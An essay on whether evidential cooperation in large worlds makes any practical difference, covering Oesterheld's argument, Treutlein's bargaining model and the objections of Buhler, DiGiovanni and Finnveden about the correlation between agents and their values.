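# Does evidential cooperation in large worlds make any practical difference?

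## The argument for cooperating across a large universe, and the objection that it changes nothing

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that an agent should give weight to the values of similar agents in distant parts of the universe, because doing so is evidence that they give weight to hers. No signal can pass between the parties. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) states it most fully, under the older name multiverse-wide superrationality. Some people accept every theoretical step in that paper and still doubt that ECL gives anyone a reason to act differently.

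### Playing against a copy

The argument starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect, and each cares only about her own payoff. In each box of the table, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

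Each player can either give the other player 2 by cooperating or keep 1 by defecting. Defecting therefore leaves a player with exactly 1 more, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Now let player 2 be an exact copy of player 1, deterministic and in identical circumstances. The copies cannot choose differently, so only two of the four outcomes are possible. This doesn't change the choice of someone who follows causal decision theory, on which only the effects of an act count. Her choice has no effect on the copy's, so she treats the copy's choice as fixed and defects, because defecting is better either way. The copy defects too. Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what it indicates as well as what it causes. If player 1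 cooperates, she learns that her copy cooperates too, and she gets 2, whereas if she defects, she learns that her copy defects, and she gets 1. So on the evidential view she cooperates.

Acausal influence is the usual name for the degree to which one's choice is evidence about another agent's choice without causing it. Despite the name, nothing has to travel from one player to the other. It also comes in degrees. Suppose player 2 is merely similar to player 1, and matches her choice 80% of the time. Then cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting has 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4, so cooperation still wins, though narrowly. Oesterheld gives a general rule for such pairs. Cooperate when

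b_other > b_own / (P(C|C) − P(C|D))

where b_other is what cooperating gives the other player and b_own is what defecting keeps. The bracket measures how much likelier the other player is to cooperate if one cooperates oneself. At 80% it comes to 0.6, so a gift has to be worth at least 1.67 times what it costs.

### From one copy to a universe of strangers

On Earth, Oesterheld thinks, this rarely matters. People seldom know that a stranger reasons the way they do, they usually meet more than once, and ordinary reciprocity does the job. A universe with enough agents in it is another matter. His argument needs roughly five premises:

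1. The universe is very large and contains a vast number of agents.
2. Some of those agents make choices that correlate with human choices, in particular the choice whether to cooperate in this way.
3. Some of the correlated agents have different values.
4. They have universe-wide values, and so do the humans in question: both care about what happens in regions they can never affect.
5. Each can benefit the others' values at an acceptable cost to her own.

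If all five hold, then an agent who promotes other agents' values in her own region gets evidence that many agents elsewhere are doing the same, and that some of them are promoting her values. An evidential decision theorist should help whenever the extra help she can then expect for her values outweighs what she gives up.

A universe that is infinite in space would satisfy the first premise, as would the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so the argument doesn't need a more exotic multiverse. In a universe that large, weak correlations can add up. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents have no relevant correlation with humans. If a billion remain, and one person's cooperating makes each of them just one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she can expect 10 million more cooperators.

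The third premise carries more weight than it seems to. If every correlated agent already shared one's values, there would be next to nothing to trade. Oesterheld's defence is that a decision theory concerns how to pursue goals and leaves open which goals to have. Twenty sadists whose prize is an hour of torturing someone could cooperate on evidential grounds just as well as twenty saints. He adds an observation from closer to home: the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik agree that decision theory should go beyond causal effects, and their values differ a good deal. (Two people is not much of a sample, and the critics go after exactly this premise.)

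His hopeful case for the fifth premise is a person who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it a bit further, for a gain of 1, or create a happy society with art and science, worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about such things. Far away, someone who loves art and interesting things lives in a world full of them, but also full of misery that she could easily relieve. If each does what the other values, both end up much better off by their own values. His hopeless case is a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel the queen turns into staples is steel she can't use for paperclips, and the king faces the same tradeoff, so they have nothing to offer each other.

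The suffering reducer never hears from the art lover, and she doesn't need help from the art lover in particular. Oesterheld illustrates this with a "donation ladder": people stand in a long line, nobody knows her own place in it, and each can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next person down. No one can ever repay the person above her. But whoever gives has evidence that the person above, who thinks the same way and faces the same choice, gives as well. With near-perfect correlation between their choices, she expects about $5 if she gives and $2 if she doesn't. In the same way, a human could sensibly help agents who will never be able to help anyone on Earth. The only agents she can safely leave out are those who don't reason like this, because leaving them out is no evidence that anybody will leave her out. She also gains nothing by faking it, since half-hearted help from her is evidence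 of half-hearted help elsewhere.

ECL differs from what people usually mean by "acausal trade". The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* describes acausal trade as a conditional bargain ("I do this thing for you if you do this other thing for me"), often between agents who simulate each other, and ECL as relying on direct correlation.

### The compromise utility function

How much weight should the others' values get? In the simplest case, as much as one's own. Oesterheld takes n perfectly correlated agents, each of whom can produce either b_own for her own values or b_other for each of k agents picked at random. If all of them help, there are n helpers, and each helper picks any given agent with probability k/n. So each agent can expect

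n × (k/n) × b_other = k × b_other

and helping is better whenever k × b_other > b_own. Her own values get no priority in that formula. With k = 1, she should work for a stranger's values as soon as she can serve them even slightly more efficiently than her own.

Real situations are lopsided, so he generalises to a compromise utility function: a weighted sum of the cooperators' utility functions that each of them maximises in her own region,

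u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ.

The cooperators are the agents over whom one has acausal influence and who reason about cooperation in a similar way. The use of a weighted sum comes from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If the compromise never ranks one prospect below another that no party likes better, it must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and even permits putting all the weight on oneself. Oesterheld argues for impartial weights, which are the same for everyone and set so that everyone gains equally. If two parties each favour themselves, there will be cases where each could take x or give the other slightly more than x. Both will take x, and both will end up slightly worse off than if both had given. He had no general proof that biased weights waste gains, and no settled formula for the impartial ones.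 He leaned towards rescaling the utility functions to a common variance before adding them, though Johannes Treutlein has since criticised normalised sums of this kind.

A two-person example of his shows the sum at work. Agent 1 likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. Tomorrow each will get one press of a button on a distant cake machine, which makes only one flavour. She can send one cake to herself or 1.2 cakes to the other agent. Today neither knows the flavour; say the odds are even. With u₁ = 2 × strawberry + vanilla and u₂ = strawberry + 2 × vanilla, each counting the cake that agent receives, the payoffs to agents 1 and 2 are:

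| Policy for both | Machine makes strawberry | Machine makes vanilla | Average for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the cake to oneself | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| Send the cake to the other | 2.4 and 1.2 | 1.2 and 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Maximise u₁ + u₂ | 4.4 and 0 | 0 and 4.4 | 2.2 |

Maximising the shared sum gives all the cake to whoever likes the flavour more, which is the best deal for both agents before they know the flavour. Once they know it, the loser would rather back out, so Oesterheld wants cooperators to commit before they learn such facts. When the machine makes strawberry, agent 1 presses the same button she would have pressed out of self-interest, while agent 2 does the opposite of what she would have done. So an agent can belong to a compromise with large gains and still act exactly as she would have without it.

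### What Oesterheld thought would change

Oesterheld thought humans should change some things, though he called many of his suggestions tentative. He conceded that nobody can currently say what ECL implies about abortion, mass surveillance or the death penalty, because nobody knows enough about what distant agents want. So he looked for advice that could hold even without that knowledge.

Some of Oesterheld's recommendations concern moral advocacy. Someone who cares about suffering more than most people do, in a society with an average concern for it, would normally try to make her society care more. Under ECL, her advocacy is evidence that agents who care less than average about suffering are trying to make their own societies care less, and the two efforts offset each other. Oesterheld therefore recommends against such advocacy, except where a society's values are far from the cooperators'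 average, in which case everyone might gain from moving them towards that average.

He would put more effort into values that many cooperators probably share, such as welfare, justice and freedom, and less into loyalties to a particular nation or religion, because a dollar spent on a shared concern counts in many terms of the sum at once. He didn't think this argument was conclusive, since some agents may care only about their idiosyncratic concerns and would lose from the shift. He also thought that utilitarians, himself included, are at one extreme, and that the compromise favours a more pluralistic morality than theirs.

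The argument also strengthens the case for ordinary cooperation on Earth. Suppose two groups here are in the prisoner's dilemma from the first table, and both groups' values are common across the universe. A bystander with no stake in the outcome would now add up their payoffs: 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does, and 2 if neither does. Each group she persuades to cooperate is therefore worth 1 to her.

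His last two suggestions do not directly promote any particular values. One is to spread ECL itself. By his reckoning, a person who persuades two others has doubled her impact. The other is to build advanced AI that reasons its way to ECL, mainly by getting its decision theory right. He preferred this to writing a guess at the compromise directly into an AI's goals, because a capable AI could correct human mistakes about the compromise and could abandon it if it found nobody else out there. He suspected that work in this area might be among the most effective options for effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with limited resources.

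### Three ways for it to make no difference

Many people will already have rejected the argument. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% took the causal side in Newcomb's problem, a close relative of the copy case, and only about 20% took the evidential side. Others may doubt that the universe is large enough. The objection that ECL makes no practical difference applies even if we grant both evidential decision theory and a large universe. Jim Buhler (2023), in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, says that he "100%" buys the argument in theory but that for humans it is still not worth thinking about in practice. Even the FAQ, which is sympathetic to ECL, treats the size of ECL's implications as an open question that "certainly deserves more investigation".

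"It makes no difference" could mean three different things, and an answer to one of them may leave the other two untouched.

The objection could mean that even a perfect compromise, with impartial weights and full compliance, leaves the parties only slightly better off by their own values. The limiting case is Oesterheld's variant of the steel monarchs example, in which each monarch becomes more efficient the more she makes of one product. The best joint plan is then for each to make only her own favourite, as she would have done anyway. The suffering reducer, with her hundredfold favour, is at the other end of the range. Where real civilisations fall in that range depends on their resources and values, so decision theory alone won't settle it.

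Or it could mean that the weights fall almost entirely on one's own values. The possible gains from trade might be enormous, but the agents whose choices correlate with one's own would mostly want the same things already. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making on which this is plausible. Buhler, who regards DiGiovanni's version of the case as the better one, adds an alternative: the correlated agents either roughly share one's values or have values that are hardly predictable. In practice the two come to the same thing, because either way she is left maximising what she was maximising before. (Oesterheld had anticipated the worry about unpredictable values, and replied that nobody has special grounds for thinking her own values the common ones.)

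Finally, it could mean that the compromise gives good advice that people already have other reasons to follow. The thought experiment stipulates that the suffering reducer cares only about suffering. If she also gave the happy society just 2% of the weight that its admirers give it, it would be worth 2 to her, against 1 for her usual work, and she would build it without considering aliens. Moral hedging, which means giving weight to several moral views in proportion to one's credence in each, can lead to the same choice. MacAskill (2019) notes in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* that a number of philosophers already think decisions should take account of fundamental moral uncertainty as well as uncertainty about the facts.

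Oesterheld partly invites this last version of the objection. He presents William MacAskill's work on moral uncertainty as one form of the pluralism that ECL supports, and he says he found his favourite method for setting the weights in that literature. ECL would not be redundant if it sometimes led to different decisions than these other reasons do, and Lukas Finnveden has since tried to put rough numbers on some of those differences. Oesterheld had suggested some himself, pointing out that someone who gave weight to everyone's preferences for purely moral reasons would have no motive to spread ECL or to worry about which decision theory an AI ends up using.

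## How much a compromise can gain: Treutlein's model

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, works out how much better off a perfectly working compromise would leave each party, given their resources, values and beliefs. Oesterheld's examples can't settle this because he picked the numbers: the suffering reducer gets a hundredfold favour, and the two monarchs with their steel have nothing to trade. Treutlein treats ECL as a bargaining problem, although the parties never meet or bargain. They still have to settle on the same compromise out of many, and he thinks similar agents elsewhere are more likely to find a rule for choosing it if the rule rests on simple principles.

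### Alice and Bob

His first example has two players who know everything about each other. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5, and either can spend units on Alice's goals or on Bob's. Each unit spent on Alice's goals adds 1 to her utility. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so that x units from one player yield √(2x). If Alice spends A on her own goals and Bob spends B on Alice's goals, then

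Alice's utility = A + B

Bob's utility = √(2(10 − A)) + √(2(5 − B))

If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If each instead spends one unit on the other's goals, Alice loses 1 and gains 1 from Bob. Bob loses 0.33 by giving up his fifth unit and gains 1.41 from Alice's first unit. The table compares this with other arrangements. The first and last rows are Treutlein's, and the rest follow from his utility functions.

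| Arrangement | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Each goes alone | 10 | 3.16 |
| They swap one unit | 10 | 4.24 |
| Best for Bob, with Alice no worse off than alone | 10 | 4.47 |
| Best for Alice, with Bob no worse off than alone | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 11.31 | 3.84 |

The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get with no deal. Here each player spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, and the gains are 1.31 and 0.68. Multiplying the gains avoids having to compare Alice's utility with Bob's. If Bob's utilities were all 100 times larger, every product would be 100 times larger too, so the same outcome would still have the largest product.

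Treutlein prefers this solution to its main rival partly because it follows from plausible axioms, and partly because it also comes out of several models of real bargaining, such as one in which players take turns making offers. He adds that Google Scholar searches turn up more than ten times as many papers on it as on the rival. (He admits that this may owe something to John Nash's fame, which presumably doesn't extend to other galaxies.)

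### One sum for everyone, but which?

Oesterheld had argued that all cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of utility functions, but had not proved in general that departing from it wastes gains. Treutlein proves this for cases where utilities add up across universes and each player's options form a smooth frontier. In these cases, unless all players maximise the same sum, the outcome is not Pareto optimal, meaning that someone could do better without anyone else doing worse.

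To illustrate the theorem, suppose Alice maximises her own utility plus 1 times Bob's, while Bob counts his own utility 3 times as heavily as Alice's. Alice will spend half a unit on Bob's goals and Bob will keep 4.5 units for himself, giving her a utility of 10 and him 4. If both had used a weight of 2 for Bob, each would have spent 2 units on his goals, for utilities of 11 and 4. The different weights therefore leave Alice one unit worse off and Bob no better off. Whenever two players trade off the same two goals at different rates, both goals can gain if each player shifts slightly towards the one she can advance with less sacrifice than the other player.

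The theorem requires everyone to use the same weights, but the weights needn't be impartial. A sum that heavily favours Alice is just as efficient if Bob uses it too. Oesterheld favours choosing the weights by variance normalisation, which rescales everyone's utility functions to a common variance. Treutlein notes that MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argue for this method because, under strong assumptions of ignorance, it gives every party the same chance of swaying the result.

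He objects that it can leave a cooperator worse off than no deal at all. In his counterexample, two players each have a selfish option and an alternative:

| | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the selfish option | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 chooses the alternative | −1 | 3 |
| Only player 2 chooses the alternative | −3 | −1 |
| Both choose the alternative | −4 | 2 |

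The two utility functions already have equal variance across the four outcomes, so normalising doesn't change their relative scale, and the second row has the largest total. Player 1 must therefore give up 1 so that player 2 can have 3. Player 2 cannot compensate her, since his only other option leaves them both worse off.

Treutlein rejects the reply that player 1 should have signed up before learning which player she was. He argues that even then she would have some beliefs about her likely position, and would have no reason to join unless the deal was good for her given those beliefs. That seems the right standard for ECL, which appeals to each agent's own values throughout. Treutlein would choose the outcome first, for instance with the Nash solution, and then work out the weights. For Alice and Bob, the weights are 1 for her and about 1.92 for him.

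### Strangers in other universes

Real cooperators don't know each other's goals or resources. In Treutlein's full model, each of n players lives in a separate universe and has a type, which fixes both her values and what she can do for other values. She knows her own type and has beliefs about everyone else's: p(t'|t) is the probability that a player of type t gives to any other player's being of type t'. Utilities are additive, so a player's total is the sum of what each universe contributes. Total utilitarians, who add up wellbeing wherever it occurs, fit this assumption. People who care about average wellbeing across all universes don't. A player of type t then expects

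EU(t) = u(t→t) + (n − 1) × Σ p(t'|t) × u(t'→t)

where u(t'→t) is what a player of type t' produces for the values of type t, and the sum runs over all types, including her own.

The first term is what she does for herself in her own universe, and with many players it hardly matters. Treutlein's version of the prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. Each player can cooperate, producing 2 for each of two types, or defect, producing 3 for her own type and nothing for the other. Any other player is equally likely to be of either type, and suppose that everyone chooses alike. With one other player, a player can expect 2 + 2 = 4 from cooperating and 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 from defecting. With ten others, she can expect 2 + 20 = 22 from cooperating and 3 + 15 = 18 from defecting. She still gives up 1 of her own production for herself by cooperating, but each additional player adds 0.5 to the expected advantage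 of cooperating.

When n is large, then, a compromise benefits type t if

Σ p(t'|t) × (what t gains when type t' switches to the compromise) > p(t|t) × (what t loses when type t switches)

with the sum now running over the other types only. The loss on the right is almost entirely other people's sacrifice. Everyone who shares her values also switches to the compromise, in universes where they would otherwise have worked for those values alone.

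Treutlein also shows that the same probabilities can account for a player's doubts about whether the others are cooperators. If she thinks that agents with different values are less likely to reason as she does than agents who share her values, she gives them less weight, exactly as if they were rarer. So p(t'|t) measures how common type t' is among cooperators, which may be very different from how common it is in the universe.

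Nguyen and Aldred, in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, reach a similar result with a simpler model. Out of a million agents, 10,000 share one's values. Each agent can either take $1 for her own values or have $3 divided equally among everyone's. One's choice raises the probability that each like-minded agent chooses the same by 0.2 percentage points, and the probability that each of the other agents does by 0.1 percentage points. Taking the dollar then brings one's values about $21 in expectation, and sharing brings about $30. If both kinds of influence are halved, the figures fall to roughly $11 and $15, so sharing is still better. Its advantage depends on the ratio between the two kinds of influence, and would disappear if one's influence on the other agents were only a third of one's influence on the like-minded.

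### What makes the gain large or small

Someone who has been pursuing only her own values can usually begin to help others while giving up very little, because her last units of effort were doing the least for her own goals and the first units she spends on a neglected goal do the most for it. With square-root returns, diverting 2% of her resources reduces what she achieves for her own goals by 1% and achieves 14% of what her full resources could have achieved for the neglected goal. Treutlein credits the general point to the economist Robin Hanson, who called it "marginal charity".

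Although the first concession sacrifices little, the total gain from compromise may still be small. If the frontier curves sharply just beyond the starting point, further concessions soon require large sacrifices. The best compromise is then very close to what everyone was already doing, so there is almost nothing to gain and the objection is correct.

How far the concessions should go also depends on beliefs. Take two symmetric types with equal resources and square-root returns, and let p be the probability that another player is of the other type. If everybody gives away a share s of her resources, then each other universe is worth an expected

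(1 − p) × √(1 − s) + p × √s

to a player. The best share is p² / ((1 − p)² + p²), and the gain over going alone is √(1 + (p/(1 − p))²) − 1. When p is small, both are roughly proportional to p². Treutlein, following Stuart Armstrong, calls this the "double decrease". As the other type becomes less likely, each favour from it counts for less in expectation, and because of that everyone also does smaller favours.

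Treutlein repeats the exercise with logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. The best share to give away is then p, and the gain depends on r, the resources available to each player. The table shows illustrative values calculated from these formulas.

| p | Square root: share given away | Square root: gain | Logarithmic: share given away | Logarithmic: gain, r = 100 | Logarithmic: gain, r = 1 billion |
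|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns and p = 0.1, the sceptic can reasonably dismiss the gain as small. A player gives away about an eightieth of her resources and gains as much as she would from having 1.2% more resources. The logarithmic gain in the last column is only 9.4%, but a player acting alone would need about seven times the resources to match it, because extra resources do so little for her.

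The logarithmic figures depend on where utility is set to zero. Treutlein sets it to zero at one unit of resources and doesn't let it go negative, so a goal that nobody serves counts as zero, whereas a pure logarithm would make it minus infinity. As a result, trade stops once p × r falls below 1, which for r = 100 happens when p is under 1%.

He takes the logarithmic case from Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", a future that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asks what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times its present resources, and an article with the same title works through the arithmetic of sharing them. Two parties who each hold half of everything today would both be a thousand times richer after an equal split. If one of them took 90% instead, she would be 1,800 times richer, but on a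 logarithmic scale that adds less than a tenth to her gain. Reaching a deal therefore matters far more than getting a larger share. The article concerns rivals who can meet and fight, but the same logarithmic curve explains why distant cooperators would give so much away, since they lose little value by doing so.

Linear returns are the least favourable case for compromise. If every unit of resources does equal good for either goal, giving one away loses 1 − p and gains p, so no one should give any away while p is below one half. Trade then needs another source of gain, such as a player who can serve the other type's values with fewer resources than her own. At p = 0.1, a favour must benefit the other type's values more than nine times as much as it sets back her own. The suffering reducer's hundredfold favour would still be worthwhile with p just above 1%.

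We can't assume that returns diminish, because someone who values every additional happy life equally might face nearly linear returns even with a galaxy to spend. But trade can be worthwhile even if returns don't diminish for everyone, since Alice's returns were linear and she still gained from trading with Bob. Nguyen and Aldred also expect gains from comparative advantage and from goals that combine well. They quote a thought experiment by Richard Ngo in which one society pursues only individual happiness and another only meaningful relationships. The first could make its people's relationships more meaningful without reducing their happiness much, and the second could make its people happier without making their relationships much less meaningful.

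### What Treutlein had to assume

The model assumes that all players start with a common prior, meaning the same probabilities over types before each player learns her own. Treutlein calls this unrealistic for ECL and says relaxing it might reduce the gains or "completely break the analysis". He also assumes finitely many agents, although he thinks a universe large enough for ECL is most likely infinite. If there are about as many types as players, one's own universe can no longer be left out of the calculation, because each type may have only a few members.

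Coalitions are another difficulty. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each by going alone. The Nash solution for all three gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. But the third has little to offer the first two, who could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other and so have little reason to include her. Treutlein proves that with additive utilities some stable arrangement always exists, at least if those left out don't make threats, but the Nash solution isn't always stable.

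A second example casts doubt even on the starting point for measuring gains. Three players who act alone get 5, 5 and 15, the third doing well because the others' own projects happen to benefit her. If the first two instead cooperate on a goal they share, they get 8 each, but she drops to 5. No arrangement gives them 8 each and her 15. Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against measuring gains from the outcome in which everyone acts alone, but he has no settled replacement.

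Treutlein does show that beliefs of the form "if I cooperate, so will they" can be consistent. Any compromise that is at least as good for every type as going alone is a dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In such an equilibrium, nobody expects to do better by choosing differently, given what each player's choice indicates about the others' choices. But going alone is also a dependency equilibrium, so we can't use this concept to decide which beliefs to hold. Deciding is hard because the other agents are trying to form beliefs about us at the same time. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft, connected this problem to his own reasons for being "skeptical about ECL having practical implications for humans".

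Treutlein meant the model to develop the theory of ECL and did not present it as ready to apply. He lists the actual distribution of values among cooperators as an open question. DiGiovanni and Buhler both give reasons to think that only a small share of cooperators have different and knowable values, which would put humans near the bottom of the table.

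## Whose values count in the compromise, and how heavily

In Treutlein's model, the gains from cooperation shrink quickly as it becomes less likely that another cooperator has different values. Buhler and DiGiovanni argue that the agents whose choices correlate with ours mostly want what we want, which would make such differences unlikely. Buhler also argues that even if many of them want something else, we can't find out what, so our own values remain the best guide.

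### Do agents who choose alike also want alike?

Buhler argues that for two agents' decisions to correlate, they must accept the same kind of decision theory, process information similarly enough to reach the same beliefs about whether they are correlated, and have met compatible evidence. He uses himself to illustrate how unstable human reasoning is on these points. On an ambitious day, he would start by assuming that he has no correlation with a stranger, look for reasons to revise that assumption, and then calculate whether to cooperate. On a less ambitious day, he would decide that the assumption wasn't worth questioning and defect. If he can't count on his own decisions matching from one day to the next, they seem unlikely to correlate with an alien's.

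When two agents' decisions correlate, he thinks the most likely explanation is a shared origin in genes, experiences or cognitive architecture. He compares them to two animals that look and behave exactly alike, which are probably related because convergent evolution produces such lookalikes much more rarely. He also imagines a woman who plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma just after lunch. Nearly everyone would bet that she is more likely to match her self from before lunch than a random cooperator elsewhere in the universe who shares no origin with her. But genes and experiences also shape what people value. The agents who correlate with her are therefore not a random sample of the universe's cooperators, and we should expect her own values to be overrepresented among them.

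That much is plausible, but values can be overrepresented without being nearly universal. The lunch example compares one near-copy with one stranger, whereas ECL depends on totals, and there may be vastly more strangers than near-copies. Buhler treats correlation as all-or-nothing for simplicity, which leaves no room for weak correlations to add up. Also, if a change of mood can stop the woman from matching a stranger, it can stop her from matching someone who shares her values, and the case for compromise survives if both kinds of influence fall together. This fragility would make the compromise collapse only if it weakened her correlation with people who have other values more than her correlation with people who share hers.

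Buhler doesn't claim that it does. He says he hasn't thought carefully enough about whether correlated agents with different values exist in non-trivial numbers, and he allows that even a tiny proportion of them might leave sizeable gains if the total is enormous. He uses the argument from shared origins mainly to show that we can't infer these agents' values from those of cooperators in general.

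DiGiovanni makes the stronger claim that, on a model of decision-making he presents only as a sketch, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He applies his scepticism to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences too. If he is right about superintelligences, leaving the matter to wiser successors wouldn't rescue ECL either. He has since written that the argument "basically holds up". But "much more correlated" could mean three times or a million times, with very different consequences for p.

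### The case that values make little difference

Oesterheld's defence, which used the example of twenty cooperating sadists, was that a decision theory doesn't determine which goals to have. He needs this only for the decision whether to cooperate, and he concedes that if our decision didn't correlate with those of agents who have other values, cooperating with them would be mostly unnecessary. His defence shows that good reasoning is compatible with almost any values, but it doesn't address Buhler's argument, which is about how often agents with different values reason alike.

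*Implications of ECL* (Finnveden, 2023) makes a more direct argument about two groups who give priority to the far future. Upside-focused longtermists want above all to bring about a great deal of good, and downside-focused longtermists want above all to prevent terrible outcomes, typically suffering. The argument for caring about the other group's values is almost the same for members of both groups. If nothing in a person's reasoning depends on her values, her decision should be equally good evidence about what members of either group will decide.

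People in both groups have thought about ECL in similar ways, which Finnveden thinks makes the argument more robust. They still disagree about what matters most, even though they belong to the same species and live on the same planet. For Buhler's premise about origins, this means that a shared origin can explain why two people reason alike about cooperation but doesn't guarantee that they want the same things.

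Finnveden also gives an argument against his own. What anyone knows about how people respond to ECL comes mostly from watching what others decide. A person's own decision may therefore be evidence mainly about actors who are especially similar to her and who feel much the same about such arguments in much the same circumstances. Shared values might be part of that similarity. Finnveden has in mind a fairly broad class of actors for whom values are, or go along with, one of the key similarities, not just exact duplicates, who are too few to account for most of her influence.

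He leaves the question open. Taking his uncertainty into account, he feels that his decisions are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do, so he should care at least 10% as much about those other values as about his own. He bases this figure on judgement rather than a model. He would be surprised if ECL told us to give the values of random aliens more than half the priority of our own.

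A weight of 10%, Finnveden's minimum, has modest consequences in some cases. With two equally common sets of values and Treutlein's square-root returns, a person should give away about 1% of her resources, and she gains about 0.5%. With logarithmic returns, she should give away about 9%. If she can do a favour worth a hundred times what she gives up, like the one open to the suffering reducer, the favour still counts for ten times her loss after the 10% weight is applied. She would therefore notice the compromise mainly when a favour helps others far more than it sets her back, or when her own goals have steeply diminishing returns.

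At the opposite extreme, a commenter on the forum post *Acausal normalcy* reasons that he is one sample among countless others, so his own values should guide his actions "only to a very minor degree". That would follow if the agents who correlate with him were a random draw from the whole universe, but Buhler's argument from shared origins is a good reason to doubt that they are.

Acausal influence needn't be mutual, which complicates the question of whose values count. Suppose that A's choice is evidence about B's, B's is evidence about C's, and C's is evidence about A's, but not the other way round. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* tentatively concludes that A should help C, the agent whose choice is evidence about her own. Doing so is evidence that B follows the same rule and helps A. If A helped B instead, that would be evidence that B helps C, which does nothing for A. On this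 view, A should count the values of the agents who have acausal influence over her, and they may not be the agents she has influence over.

### A wager on large numbers

Perhaps it doesn't matter if correlation with agents who hold different values is unlikely, provided the stakes are high enough in the cases where it exists. *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein 2018) offers three wagers that ECL should guide action, and Buhler cites it for a wager in favour of assuming that correlated agents with different values exist. Such a wager compares how many agents one's choice bears on under each hypothesis.

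Suppose a woman is 90% confident that her choice is evidence about only 1,000 near-copies, all of whom share her values. She gives a 10% chance to a broader hypothesis, that her choice is equally strong evidence about a million agents, 40% of whom have different values. The expected number of correlated agents is 900 + 100,000 = 100,900, and 40,000 of them have different values. She should therefore act as if p were about 0.4, although she thinks it is probably zero. The hypothesis she considers likely hardly affects the answer, because if it is true, her choice is evidence about relatively few agents.

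Now suppose that only 1% of the million have different values. The broad hypothesis dominates exactly as before, but p is about 0.01. The wager gives her a reason to bet on correlating with agents who aren't near-copies, but not to think that those agents have different values, which was the point in dispute. DiGiovanni could accept that her choice bears on a million non-copies and still expect most of them to share her values.

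The FAQ denies that small influences force anyone into a wager. It borrows an illustration from Oesterheld. If each draw from a box of a million balls has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains plenty of blue balls. Likewise, someone with a small, independent chance of influencing each of many agents almost certainly influences some of them. The independence matters because someone who doubts that agents with different values ever correlate with her has a single doubt about all of them, which adding more agents won't remove.

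In *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (Center on Long-Term Risk), Lukas Gloor also rejects any strong wager based on the wider scope that ECL gives our decisions. (MSR stands for multiverse-wide superrationality.) A larger compromise includes more agents, but each of them then has more value systems to serve and less attention for each one. He thinks the gains come from shared priorities and from people doing what they are comparatively good at, and that the number of participants contributes little.

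### Helping values one doesn't know

Buhler regards ignorance as his best argument. He thinks ECL should change someone's priorities only if three things are true:

1. A non-trivial number of the agents who correlate with her have different values.
2. She can find out what those values are and in what proportions, and can derive from this a compromise or at least some useful rules of thumb.
3. She knows which actions would serve the compromise better than pursuing her own values would.

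He challenges the second condition. Until someone shows that it holds, he would assume that people best serve the compromise by doing what they would have done anyway. He calls this default the "no-big-deal prior". There are many more ways to promote something irrelevant than to promote the right thing, so someone who guesses is likely to give up something of their own and get nothing back.

The argument from shared origins means that an agent can't survey all the cooperators in the universe and assume that hers resemble them. Buhler also considers the weaker assumption that those of her cooperators with different values are typical of cooperators in general. He thinks it would be "incredibly surprising" if everyone with different values were about equally likely to end up correlated with her. Tracing all the ways an agent could come to correlate with her, and predicting the values each would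 produce, would take simulations that need too much computation to be worth running.

The FAQ is more hopeful, suggesting that even if only a narrow set of agents can cooperate with us, their values might be roughly representative of a larger group that is easier to study, such as all civilisations that arose through evolution. Both views rest mostly on intuition. Buhler admits this of his own argument, but says his intuitions are informed by the conditions he worked out for correlation. He adds that people who disagreed with him seemed to assume that a shared decision theory was nearly sufficient.

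His default, however, is itself a guess that one's own values make up nearly all of the compromise, and Oesterheld's reply that nobody has special grounds for such a guess applies here too. A person who is unsure of the proportions can also still estimate them. If she thinks it equally likely that 0% or 40% of her cooperators have some other set of values, and the total number of cooperators is the same either way, she can use 20%.

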